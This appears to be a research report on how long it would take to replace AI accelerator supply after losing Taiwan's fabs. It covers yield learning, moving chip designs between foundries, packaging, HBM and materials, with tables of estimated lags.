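Intel's two newest processes fall on either side of that rate. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* reports 0.5 defects per cm² on 14A in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by the first quarter of 2027. To hit the target, which it hasn't yet reached, Intel would have to halve the defect density every three and a half to six months on a development line, where experiments have priority. The 18A process had 0.4 defects per cm² in August 2024, according to TechPowerUp. The research firm BlueFin, cited by TechSpot, thinks this had probably fallen to about 0.1 by mid-2026. If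 both figures are right, 18A's defect density halved about every 11 months.

Engineers learn faster from higher volume, which gives them more failures to study, and from a wider variety of products, which expose different weak spots. TSMC named both as the main drivers of falling defect density when it presented its N2 process in April 2025, and it had more designs coming in for N2 than for earlier nodes at the same stage. TSMC has a large volume advantage over Intel. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, a blog post, estimates N2 capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with other estimates as high as 140,000. For Intel's 18A, Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, gives a figure of up to 15,000 wafers a month at Intel's two sites.

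If Taiwan were lost, TSMC's customers would bring Intel and Samsung the orders and variety of designs they now lack. Intel's and Samsung's yields might then improve faster than they have so far. But the processing time would stay the same, or could even increase, because wafers wait longer in queues when a fab is full.

### Copying a process and starting a new one

Intel developed its "Copy Exactly" method while moving processes from its development fab to its production fabs. Before that, receiving factories had more freedom to choose equipment and settings, and their yields often fell behind and recovered slowly. Under Copy Exactly, the new factory copies everything that might affect the process unless that is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Intel engineer Chris McDonald described the method in the company's technical journal in 1998.

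Engineers match the two factories in stages. They first compare what goes into each machine, such as voltages, chemical purity and water temperature. Next they compare what each machine does to a test wafer, then measurements on product wafers partway through the line, and finally electrical results and yield. If the yields differ, they can work back through the stages to find where the difference begins. The original fab's measurements show what each value should be, so engineers don't have to guess which of hundreds of steps is at fault.

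A fab that copies another successfully starts close to the original's current defect density. At the illustrative rate above, it skips about a year of learning, as well as the years spent developing the process. It still has to qualify its own line and increase wafer output gradually. TSMC's first Arizona fab copied a process family that had been in production for more than four years, and it soon reached yields comparable with Taiwan's.

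A crisis could cut engineers off from what they need to copy a production line. They need data from the original line and, when results don't match, help from people who have run it. They also need the same models of machine, but toolmakers would rather ship their current ones. If Taiwan's fabs were out of reach, TSMC could copy its N4 process from Arizona, where it already runs. It could copy N3 from there only after its second Arizona fab had started up and reached good yield.

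TSMC has also been good at bringing up new processes. Its N7 process reached 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began, according to Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. N5 had 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, in its first months of volume production, and TSMC expected to get below 0.10 in the following quarter. Cutress thinks N5 did better than N7 partly because one EUV step can replace four steps with older machines, and each step can damage the wafer.

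TSMC has published the shape of the defect curve for its later nodes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a chart that runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Defects fell fastest at first on N5 and more slowly on N7. Defects on N2 started higher than on N5, then dropped steeply along much the same path as on N3. TSMC said that N2 had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than N3, N5 or N7 had at the same stage. The article's chart was redrawn with an AI image generator, so exact values read from it are unreliable.

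N2 tested TSMC's skill because it was the company's first node to use transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Intel made the same change with 18A and also moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Intel was selling 18A chips by the end of 2025, but that October its CFO, David Zinsner, told analysts that yields were high enough to supply the product but too low for normal profit margins. He expected acceptable costs by the end of 2026 and industry-standard yields in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. On that schedule, 18A would reach a normal yield more than a year after volume production began, compared with nine months at most for TSMC's N7.

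A forecaster who assumes a rival foundry will replace TSMC's output should therefore ask how mature the rival's process was when that output was lost. Intel's 18A would need more capacity and somewhat fewer defects. A process still at a defect density of 0.5 would need a year or more before it could make large dies in quantity, even with the building finished and every machine installed.

### Reported yields for 18A and 2-nanometer chips

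According to Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, Tan said on November 18, 2026, that 18A yield was "now at 70%" but didn't say which measure he meant. Functional yield is the share of dies that pass basic electrical tests. Parametric yield counts only those that also meet speed and power targets. A company could also mean the share of dies it can sell, including those with some parts switched off. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026), notes that the industry usually takes an unlabeled figure to be functional yield.

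Four months earlier, a rumor had put 18A's yield at 85 percent. TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) traces it to a note from the investment bank KeyBanc that two internet users passed on to a tech website. In July, Intel gave no percentage and said only that yields were ahead of expectations. Tan's figure is the better evidence because he has access to the data and good reason to quote the highest number he can defend.

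Intel has also reported that its yields were rising about 7 percent a month in November 2025, according to TrendForce's *Intel’s Two-Front Push* (2025). John Pitzer, an Intel vice president, called that the industry average for a new ramp, as quoted in Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. He can't have meant 7 percentage points a month for a whole year, because that would add 84 points. If he meant relative growth, yield multiplies by 2.25 in a year, so a yield of 70 percent in November 2026 implies about 31 percent a year earlier.

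That doesn't fit the press reports of summer 2025, which put the yield of Panther Lake, Intel's first 18A processor, at 5 to 10 percent. Zinsner disputed them, according to Particle News. A yield of 10 percent in August 2025, growing 7 percent a month, would have reached only 28 percent by November 2026. Either the press reports were too low, or 18A improved much faster than Intel's stated rate, or the figures measure different things. Tan, quoted on SemiWiki, gave a rate of 7 to 8 percent a month and said yields were "still not quite to the industry leading standard yet".

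Samsung doesn't disclose yields, so every figure for its 2-nanometer process comes from the press or from unnamed sources. In *Exynos 2600 Test Production Run On Samsung’s 2nm Process*, Sohail relayed a claim of a 30 percent yield for an early trial run of the Exynos 2600, a phone processor, against 60 percent for a trial run of TSMC's 2-nanometer process. The Korean newspaper Munhwa later gave 40 to 50 percent, according to Notebookcheck's *Samsung Foundry 2 nm yields improve remarkably with some major caveats*. In January 2026, SamMobile cited ZDNet Korea for a yield above 50 percent, up from 37 percent in November. Wccftech then reported 60 percent, up from 20 percent in the second half of 2025, but also cited another Korean newspaper that still put the Exynos 2600's yield below 50 percent.

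According to these reports, Samsung's yield rose to 40 or 50 percent, fell to 20 or 37, and then climbed to 60. A production line can have setbacks, but the two figures for late 2025 can't both describe the same chip at the same stage. Customers' behavior is probably more informative. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* that as of September 2026 Samsung and Qualcomm had still not settled yield in their talks about 2-nanometer production. On December 2 Lee (2026) wrote in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer.

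These yields can't be compared without knowing the area of each die, as Notebookcheck points out about the Munhwa figure. It guesses that the figure refers to a phone processor of about 1.5 cm². The table below uses that area for Samsung and assumes 1 cm² for Intel. It converts each yield to a defect density with the Poisson formula, then calculates the same line's yield for an 8 cm² AI die. The last column again assumes that half of the die can tolerate defects.

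| Process and reported figure | Who gave it | Defects per cm² | Perfect 8 cm² dies | Sellable 8 cm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7, three quarters into volume production | TSMC, 2019 | 0.09 | 49% | 70% |
| TSMC N5, first months of volume production | TSMC, 2020 | 0.10–0.11 | 41–45% | 64–67% |
| Intel 18A, 70% | Tan, November 2026 | 0.36 | 6% | 24% |
| Intel 18A, 85% | KeyBanc (rumored), July 2026 | 0.16 | 27% | 52% |
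| Intel 18A, about 0.1 defects per cm² | BlueFin, mid-2026 | 0.10 | 45% | 67% |
| Samsung 2-nanometer, 50% | ZDNet Korea, January 2026 | 0.46 | 2% | 16% |
| Samsung 2-nanometer, 60% | Wccftech, 2026 | 0.34 | 7% | 26% |

The three figures for 18A all seem respectable for a laptop chip, but the most favorable implies almost three times as many good AI dies as the least favorable. The figures may still be consistent, because 18A could have both 0.1 defects per cm² and a 70 percent yield if Tan was quoting parametric yield or an average over larger dies. Until Intel specifies the die and the measure, forecasters should use the whole range of 24 to 67 percent for AI dies.

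The production stage and volume matter almost as much. A trial run can be a few batches that the best engineers watch closely, so TSMC's 60 percent yield on a trial run isn't the same achievement as Samsung's 60 percent after mass production had begun. Samsung's mass production, which had begun by October 2025, was also small at first. TrendForce's *Samsung Exynos 2600 May Cover Just 30% of Galaxy S26 Production* (2025) cited reports that low yields might limit the chip to about 30 percent of Galaxy S26 phones.

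Companies often report progress on yield without giving numbers, comparing it with a baseline that only they know. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* says that development of A14 is going well, with yield "ahead of schedule". Tan and Zinsner say that defect density on Intel's 14A is improving faster than it did on 18A, which is a low bar given how much trouble 18A had. Both statements are probably true, but they are too vague to use in a calculation.

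## Moving a chip design to another fab or another manufacturer

Nvidia couldn't use a Samsung production line to make B200s on the day Taiwan's fabs stopped, even if the line were empty and had excellent yield, because the B200's layout fits only one TSMC process. If another fab runs the same process, Nvidia can usually get chips from it in less than a year, but redesigning a chip for another manufacturer takes roughly two to three years.

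### Why a layout fits only one process

Chip designers first describe a circuit's logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, most of which doesn't depend on the manufacturer. Software then turns the code into logic gates, picks each gate from a library of ready-drawn cells, places the cells on the die and runs wires between them. The cells are specific to one manufacturing process, as are the thousands of design rules, which set limits such as the minimum distance between two wires.

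In *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide*, an interview by the chip industry trade association SEMI, Dai says that designers would like to take their RTL to any foundry, but that a new process brings constraints the old one didn't have. O'Reilly's *Porting Designs to New Processes*, a textbook extract, explains that engineers can't simply rescale a design, because resistance, capacitance and other electrical properties don't shrink in proportion to the transistors. Engineers therefore have to characterize every transistor and gate again. A signal that arrived on time in the old process may arrive too late in the new one.

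Analog circuits are harder to move than logic. An accelerator needs them to exchange data with its HBM and with other chips, and to generate its clock signal. Designers license many of these blocks from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, which draw and test a separate version for each process. If nobody sells a version for the new process, the designer has to wait for one or develop it.

### The same process at a sister fab

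When a chip moves between two fabs that run the same process, the layout stays the same, but the foundry makes a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. TSMC makes its own leading-edge masks, mostly in Taiwan, so if it lost Taiwan it would also need another place to make them.

The customer then has to prove that its own chip, made on that line, works and lasts, a step called product qualification. Engineers power up the first samples, measure their speed and power use over a range of temperatures and voltages, run life tests like those for the process itself, and test the chips in complete servers.

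The times in the earlier sections add up to a rough minimum of 29 to 38 weeks, or seven to nine months, plus the time to make the masks. Wafers spend 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, testing and packaging take 9 to 12 weeks, and a thousand-hour life test takes 6 weeks. A customer who trusts the copied process can start production wafers before the tests end, so volume output can follow soon after qualification.

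Nvidia's experience in Arizona fits this estimate. In December 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC and Nvidia were discussing production of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, at TSMC's first Arizona fab. Nvidia announced the start of production there in April 2025. In October, about ten months after the Reuters report, the companies showed the first finished wafer and declared volume production. I-Connect007 noted that the chips still had to go to Taiwan for completion.

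AMD launched its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in October 2024 and said six months later that it had validated them in Arizona. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that AMD also plans to make the sixth generation there, on TSMC's 2-nanometer process. That generation is already on sale, but AMD hasn't given a date for the Arizona version.

Both companies moved to a fab that was already making N4 chips in volume. Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerators use N3, which Arizona doesn't yet make in volume. If Taiwan's fabs stopped before Arizona was making N3 chips in volume, Nvidia's quickest option would be to order more Blackwell chips from Arizona. A forecast of AI compute should allow for Nvidia returning to this older generation, which would be available sooner but deliver less performance per wafer.

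### Another node at the same manufacturer

Some nodes can use designs made for an earlier node. TSMC made N4 compatible with N5's design rules, and Intel says 18A-P is fully compatible with 18A designs (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The designer still has to recheck the timing, order masks and qualify the chip. A year is a reasonable allowance for the whole move.

Going from N4 to N3, or from N3 to N2, requires a new layout, but the designer keeps the same foundry's support staff. The block suppliers probably have versions ready, since they usually support TSMC's nodes first. AMD's sixth-generation EPYC was the first server processor to tape out on N2. AMD announced this in April 2025 and was shipping it by December 2026, which suggests one to two years from tape-out to sale.

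If Taiwan's fabs were lost, some companies would want to move N3 designs to the older N4 process, which is available in Arizona. The same circuit takes up more area on N4. Lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 8.6 cm², and the largest AI dies are close to that limit. Engineers would have to remove part of such a chip or split it into more dies, which is more work than redrawing it.

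### Redesigning for another manufacturer

A company that takes a working chip to a new manufacturer goes through these steps:

1. It signs a contract and gets the foundry's design kit, which holds the design rules, cell libraries and electrical models.
2. It licenses analog and memory blocks for the new process, or has them developed.
3. Its engineers make a new layout and adjust it until the chip meets its speed and power targets.
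4. They verify that the logic still does the same thing, that signals arrive on time in all operating conditions, and that the layout obeys every rule.
5. They tape out the design, and the foundry makes masks and the first wafers.
6. They test the first chips and fix any faults, which may require another tape-out.
7. They qualify the product, and the foundry increases production.

TSMC's Wei told analysts in January 2026 that designing a complex chip for an advanced process takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two. He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, and his figure includes designing a new product. A company that already has working RTL can skip much of the design work. No chip designer has published how long the remaining work takes for an AI accelerator. The estimate of nine to 18 months for the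 first four steps is therefore an assumption, but it is plausible given Wei's range.

The time after tape-out is easier to estimate. The first samples and their life tests take 29 to 38 weeks, the same as at a sister fab. If the company waits for the results before starting production wafers, the wafers take another 23 to 32 weeks to become finished chips. The total is 52 to 70 weeks, or 12 to 16 months. Tesla's schedule for AI5, its next AI chip, is at the short end of this range. It called for the final tape-out in April 2026 and volume production in April 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw Computing Power*.

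A fault in the first chips adds several months. Nvidia had to change a Blackwell mask in 2024 to improve the yield, even though it was using TSMC, its usual manufacturer.

| Move | What the designer has to redo | Time to volume output |
|---|---|---|
| Same process, sister fab | Qualification, with new masks | 7–10 months |
| Compatible node, same manufacturer | Timing checks and qualification | About 1 year |
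| New node, same manufacturer | Layout, verification and qualification | 1.5–2.5 years |
| Another manufacturer | Layout, licensed blocks, verification and qualification | 2–3 years |

Only the first row is based on a completed move of an AI accelerator, and the other three are estimates from the steps and dates above. All four assume that the receiving fab has capacity for the order and acceptable yield.

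These times shouldn't be added to the time it takes to build a fab, because designers can work while the fab is being built. If a Samsung fab takes four years to open, Nvidia can have a design ready by then. The redesign delays output only at fabs that already exist when Taiwan's production is lost, or that open within the next two or three years.

### What earlier moves show

Nvidia made most of its GeForce 30 graphics chips, launched in September 2020, on Samsung's 8-nanometer process, and launched their successors in October 2022 on a TSMC 4-nanometer process. Nvidia was developing a new generation anyway and chose the foundry as part of that work. It also knew TSMC well, since TSMC made its top data-center chip of 2020, the A100. The switch is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia can change foundries in about two years, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

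Qualcomm came closer to moving a single design. Phones with its Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, made by Samsung, went on sale in December 2021, and a slightly faster version made by TSMC reached phones in July 2022. The redesign took longer than the seven months between the two releases, because TSMC needed time to make test wafers and then production wafers. Qualcomm must have taped out the TSMC version by about the autumn of 2021, before phones with the Samsung version went on sale.

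Apple used two manufacturers from the start for the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s of September 2015. Samsung made one version on a 14-nanometer process, and TSMC made the other on a 16-nanometer process. Chipworks, a chip-analysis company, measured Samsung's die at 96 square millimeters and TSMC's at 104.5. Apple said battery life differed by 2 to 3 percent in normal use. The A9 shows that a company can sell two physically different chips as one product. Apple went back to a single manufacturer, TSMC, for the next model.

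Tesla is now doing the same with AI5. Elon Musk says the versions differ slightly because TSMC and Samsung "translate designs to physical form differently" (Nam 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). The differences may be larger than that, since *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC* (Jin 2026) reports that TSMC will use a 3-nanometer process and Samsung a 2-nanometer one with a newer type of transistor. It also reports that TSMC's version is about one quarter ahead.

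The public dates for AI5 are hard to reconcile. Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla had taped out the chip with both TSMC and Samsung, and the marking on a sample he showed indicated that it was made in Korea in late March. Yet in July a Samsung engineer wrote that Samsung's version had just reached tape-out. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, puts that several months after TSMC's tape-out. The March sample may have been an earlier version. EconoTimes also reports that TSMC will make the chip in Arizona, where 3-nanometer volume production isn't due until after Tesla's April 2027 target. Unless that fab starts early, TSMC's first AI5 chips will probably come from Taiwan.

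Musk was already talking about AI5 in June 2024, so the chip will have taken at least 34 months from the start of design to volume production. Groq, a startup whose technology Nvidia has since licensed, took about as long after changing manufacturers. In August 2023 it chose Samsung's 4-nanometer process for the successor to its first chip, which GlobalFoundries had made, and Samsung reached full mass production of the Groq 3 in August 2026 (Shaik 2026, *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*). Both chips were new designs, so they are better evidence on Wei's figure than on the time needed to move a finished design.

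### Who has designs at Samsung and Intel

Groq 3 is the largest known AI order at either company. *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026) gives an estimate of 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. The current rate is nearly a third of the rate at which Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used wafers for AI chips in 2025, based on Epoch AI's numbers. Groq's chips keep their data in memory on the die and don't need HBM, which makes them easier to produce outside Taiwan. They are built for running models rather than training them, so they couldn't fully replace Blackwell or Rubin.

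Samsung will also make Tesla's AI6, this time as the only manufacturer, according to TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand*. The article, which draws on Nikkei Asia, adds that Google is considering Samsung for part of its TPU and that AMD may make server processors there. In July 2026, *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026) relayed a Korean report that Samsung had won an order for Anthropic's first chip, which was still in early planning. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node* later gave an initial volume of about 200,000 chips and named Broadcom as the designer. Neither report is confirmed. If planning began in mid-2026, Wei's figures imply that the chip won't reach volume production before 2029.

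In November 2026, Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A, an unnamed company that will use 18A-P. Stan points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced plans for 18A-P in August, and that Intel hasn't explained how the new deal differs. Rojas reports that Microsoft has hired Intel to package some of its own cloud chips, but that doesn't commit Microsoft to using Intel's wafers.

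A US defense program paid Nvidia and others to run test chips on Intel's 18A process, according to *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026). Test chips give a company measurements and some experience with the design kit, which could save it months if it later moves a design to Intel. Eight companies are looking at Intel's next node, 14A, according to an investment bank's note cited in TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly*. None has committed to it, and Intel's chief executive has warned that the company may drop 14A if no large customer commits.

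As of early December 2026, none of the four largest buyers of CoWoS packaging had announced an HBM-based accelerator to be made by Samsung or Intel. Forecasters should assume that these companies would start redesigning their main products almost from scratch.

### Could dual sourcing or AI tools shorten the redesign?

Tesla's experience suggests that developing a second version of a chip alongside the first adds about three months. After a loss of Taiwan, a company with a qualified second version could skip the redesign. It would have to pay in advance for another layout, another set of licensed blocks and masks, and a second team of engineers. For a leading-edge chip, this can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia can afford that, with more than $200 billion in annual revenue, but it has less reason to accept a slower chip from a weaker process or to take engineers off its next generation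 of chips.

Having a second version of a chip design also doesn't guarantee the capacity to make it. Samsung's 4-nanometer lines already have little spare capacity, and in a crisis Apple, Qualcomm and AMD would be bidding for the same wafers as Nvidia. Dual sourcing protects the volume the second manufacturer has agreed to make, and anything above that depends on how many other customers it can turn away.

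AI tools might speed up the work enough for a company to start late and still finish early. *Between Spark and Silicon*, by the independent researcher Wang (2026), cites Synopsys' claim that its tools sped up one route to validated RTL by as much as 50 times. That would help with a new chip, but a company moving a finished one already has its RTL. Toolmakers have also automated some of the work that a move requires. Synopsys' *Showcasing AI-Driven Analog Design Migration at Samsung SAFE Forum* describes software that moved a small analog block from Samsung's 14-nanometer process to its 5-nanometer one. According to an announcement in Semiconductor Digest, a similar flow for TSMC nodes saves weeks. Both tools move designs between nodes of a single manufacturer, and both claims come from the seller.

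Wang's main objection is that it takes longer to show that a change is safe than to write it. Changing one line of code can shift the placement and timing of a large part of the chip, and AI agents can produce more variants than engineers and their computers can check. An agent that checks another agent's work may also share its mistaken assumptions. These are good reasons not to apply a vendor's speedup to the whole schedule. They are weaker as a forecast, because AI tools are also improving quickly at verification, and comparing a redesigned chip with a working one is easier to automate than checking a new idea.

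Suppose the redesign takes 12 months and going from tape-out to volume production takes 14. If AI tools halve the redesign time, the total falls from 26 months to 20. If they make the redesign ten times faster, the total is still about 15 months, because the wafers take just as long to process.

Customers could save some of the remaining time by starting production wafers before the first samples come back, or by installing chips before the life tests end. An accelerator that fails after three years is still useful in a severe shortage, so the life tests are easier to give up than the weeks in the fab. Starting production early is riskier. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, and 75 percent ran late. A design that already works elsewhere should do better because its engineers have found most of the logic errors, but errors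 in the new layout could still ruin every wafer started early.

AI tools could help most by preventing those errors. A tool that finds a fatal fault before tape-out avoids another round of correction, which takes 18 to 24 weeks. That saves almost as much time as halving a year-long redesign.

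## Packaging, memory and materials

A new fab with good yield and a qualified design still makes only compute dies. Somebody has to join them to HBM, mount them on a substrate and test the result before it can go into a server. As of December 2026, no plant in the United States does CoWoS packaging, so AI wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab still go to Taiwan for it.

### How dies and memory become an accelerator

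TSMC first makes the interposers, several on each wafer. Machines print copper wiring on the wafer and etch narrow holes into it, then fill the holes with copper so that signals can reach the underside. The wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so TSMC doesn't need EUV machines to make it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a newer version, CoWoS-L, in which most of the interposer is resin and small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring.

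The compute wafer gets microscopic solder bumps. Testers find the working dies and a saw cuts them out. A bonding machine places the good dies and the HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, heat melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps. Other machines grind down the back of the wafer to expose the copper-filled holes, add larger bumps and cut the wafer into modules. Each module then goes onto a package substrate, a small circuit board made of layers of copper and resin. The substrate spreads the module's dense connections to a spacing that a server board can match.

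A mistake in packaging is expensive because it can ruin parts that already work. A B200 has two compute dies and eight memory stacks. If each of n parts joins correctly with probability y, and one failure spoils the package, the packaging yield is

Y = yⁿ

If a package has ten parts, a 99 percent success rate in attaching each one gives a yield of 90 percent, and a 97 percent rate gives 74 percent. A new plant that is slightly worse than TSMC's at attaching each part would therefore waste a lot of good silicon and memory.

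Replacing AI chips also takes more packaging wafers than logic wafers, because the interposer holds the memory as well as the logic. CoWoS capacity averaged about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025, if it grew steadily over the year. The four largest buyers used more than 90 percent of that to package roughly 33,000 logic wafers a month, or about one and a half packaging wafers for each logic wafer. The ratio will probably rise, because TSMC plans packages 14 times the size of the largest die a lithography machine can print, and a 12-inch wafer has room for at most five such packages.

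### Packaging plants outside Taiwan

Packaging is already scarce. In July 2026 TSMC's Wei said that its packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Four months earlier, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) had called N3 wafers the main bottleneck and said that CoWoS was easing. Wei's statement is more recent, and he can see TSMC's orders. The paper also explained that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the wafers it expects to have, so the bottleneck can shift whenever wafer supply and packaging capacity grow at different rates.

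Chiam and colleagues name ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, Amkor and Intel as alternatives to TSMC's own packaging lines. ASE and SPIL would be little help after a loss of Taiwan, because they are Taiwanese companies and do most of this work on the island. Amkor, an American company with large plants in South Korea, is a better candidate. Nvidia turned to it to package H200 accelerators intended for China. But Amkor's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost the same as a year earlier, and two of its programs for this type of packaging had yet to ramp up, according to Sean (2026), in *What Does Amkor Do?*

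Intel's method, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a large interposer. Amazon and Google are adopting it to different degrees for their AI chips. Wei has welcomed the competition because TSMC can sell more wafers if Intel packages some of them. But to move a chip from CoWoS to EMIB, its designer has to rearrange the connections and qualify the new package.

Most of the planned American capacity is in Arizona. In October 2024, TSMC and Amkor agreed that Amkor would package chips from TSMC's Phoenix fabs at a new plant in nearby Peoria. Local opposition delayed the project, and Amkor broke ground a year after the agreement. Amkor expects to finish construction in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028 (*AMKR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025).

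According to Amkor, customers had committed by September 2026 to more cleanroom space than the 33,000 square meters in the first phase. Amkor will add 60,000 square meters in a second phase, with construction due to run from late 2027 to the end of 2029, so a customer without a place in the first phase might have to wait until 2030. Accelerators won't get all of the space, because the 2024 agreement also covers InFO, a TSMC packaging method used mostly for phone processors.

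In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor (2026) announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. SemiWiki's *TSMC breaks cover with a 10-year Amkor packaging deal* notes that TSMC had never disclosed a contract that long with a partner. The deal makes Amkor less likely to cancel or shrink its Arizona plant, but production there is still planned for 2028.

TSMC's own Arizona packaging plant is further behind. In January 2026 the company was still applying for permits to build it, according to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Taiwan's investment regulator then approved $20 billion for a wafer fab and a packaging plant in Arizona (Han, 2026, *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). Early construction began during 2026, but in December EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265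 Billion Expansion* still listed packaging facilities among the plans for the site.

In South Korea, Amkor broke ground in November on a new building for AI packaging in Gwangju, where it has worked since the 1990s, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026).

| Plant | Status in December 2026 | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, EMIB lines | Running | Already producing |
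| Amkor, Peoria, phase 1 | Under construction | Early 2028 |
| Amkor, Gwangju, new building | Under construction | 2028 to early 2029 (estimate) |
| TSMC, first Arizona packaging plant | Early construction | Late 2028 at the earliest (estimate) |
| Amkor, Peoria, phase 2 | Planned | 2030 (estimate) |

Amkor has allowed 27 to 29 months from groundbreaking to production in Peoria, and the estimates for Gwangju and for TSMC's plant assume no more than that. Gwangju may be quicker because Amkor is expanding an existing site. The estimate for phase 2 assumes that production starts several months after construction ends, as planned for phase 1.

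### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea, so most of the supply would survive the loss of Taiwan. Micron is more exposed, since it makes much of its memory in Taiwan.

In 2026 HBM is scarce even without a disruption. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the newest generation, HBM4, will take nearly four times as much. Newer accelerators also use more HBM. Nvidia's Rubin has 50 percent more than the original Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. Memory makers have trouble getting good yields at the speeds Nvidia wants, and high prices for ordinary memory have weakened their incentive to switch more lines to HBM.

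A loss of Taiwan would relieve this shortage for a while, because far fewer compute dies would need memory. Phone and PC makers would also lose most of their processors and buy less memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, counted in bits. The same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM, so they would meet 20 to 27 percent of that demand. That would still help, although memory makers would need time to convert the lines.

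HBM depends on Taiwan mainly for the base die, the chip at the bottom of each stack that connects the memory to the processor. TSMC lists these dies among the products made on its N3 process. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes its own. Rubin uses HBM4, so losing Taiwan would cut off part of its memory supply as well as its compute dies. Blackwell uses the older HBM3E, whose base dies the memory makers produce themselves. That is another reason to expect Nvidia to go back to Blackwell if Taiwan is lost.

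### Masks, chemicals and engineers

If TSMC's overseas fabs lost access to the company's mask shops in Taiwan, they could keep using their existing masks until those wore out or were damaged, but they couldn't start producing a new design. Intel and Samsung have their own mask shops.

Tung found that most Taiwanese suppliers are moving only part of their operations to the United States, so Arizona will probably keep importing some chemicals from Taiwan. The evidence on gases is more reassuring. In April 2026 TSMC said that it bought specialty chemicals and gases, including helium and hydrogen, from several regions and kept a safety stock. However, it was responding to worries about supplies from the Middle East, and it didn't say how long the stock would last or which chemicals came only from Taiwan.

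A replacement chemical can change the results of a manufacturing step even if it is as pure as the original. Engineers would have to run test wafers through the whole line before relying on it, so a fab could lose several months over a material that makes up a tiny part of its costs.

Samsung and Intel have run fabs for decades with suppliers at home and in Japan, so losing Taiwanese inputs seems unlikely to stop their fabs completely. A more pessimistic view is that even these fabs would stop and that finding other suppliers would take years. The world would then have to restart its existing fabs first, and estimates that assume they keep running would be much too short.

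TSMC sent experienced engineers from Taiwan to start its first Arizona fab. If Taiwan were lost, the engineers already abroad could keep the existing lines running, but TSMC would have to take some of them off those lines to start the next one. Contract packagers have a similar problem with CoWoS, since TSMC's engineers know the process best. The more of that knowledge TSMC passes to Amkor before a crisis, the smaller this problem will be.

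Taiwanese firms also supply package substrates, spare parts for machines, and most AI servers, though they already assemble some servers in North America. Japan, South Korea and Austria have substrate makers too. There is too little evidence on spare parts to give an estimate in months.

### The slowest input sets the date

An accelerator needs all of these inputs, so the lag for accelerators is the longest of their separate lags:

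lag for accelerators = max(wafers, packaging, memory, substrates, servers, ...)

The formula works only if every lag is measured from the same date to the same level of output. It leaves out any input that a product doesn't need, such as HBM for Groq's chips.

Suppose replacement wafers arrive 30 months after the loss, replacement packaging after 42 months, and everything else sooner. The lag is 42 months rather than the 36-month average, because the wafers can't be packaged until then. Getting the packaging nine months earlier would bring the accelerators forward by nine months, while getting the wafers six months earlier wouldn't bring them forward. Speeding up packaging by more than 12 months would have no further effect unless the wafers also arrived sooner.

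Finished wafers keep well, so the fab can stockpile them. At 20,000 a month, it would have 240,000 by month 42. A packaging plant that could handle 30,000 logic wafers a month would keep up with new production and clear the stockpile in two years, while one that could handle only 20,000 would never clear it. With enough packaging capacity, part of the lost output would only be delayed.

Plants open gradually, so a forecaster will often want the output for a particular month. The scarcest input that month limits the output. If there are enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators but only enough packaging for 25,000, the month's output is 25,000.

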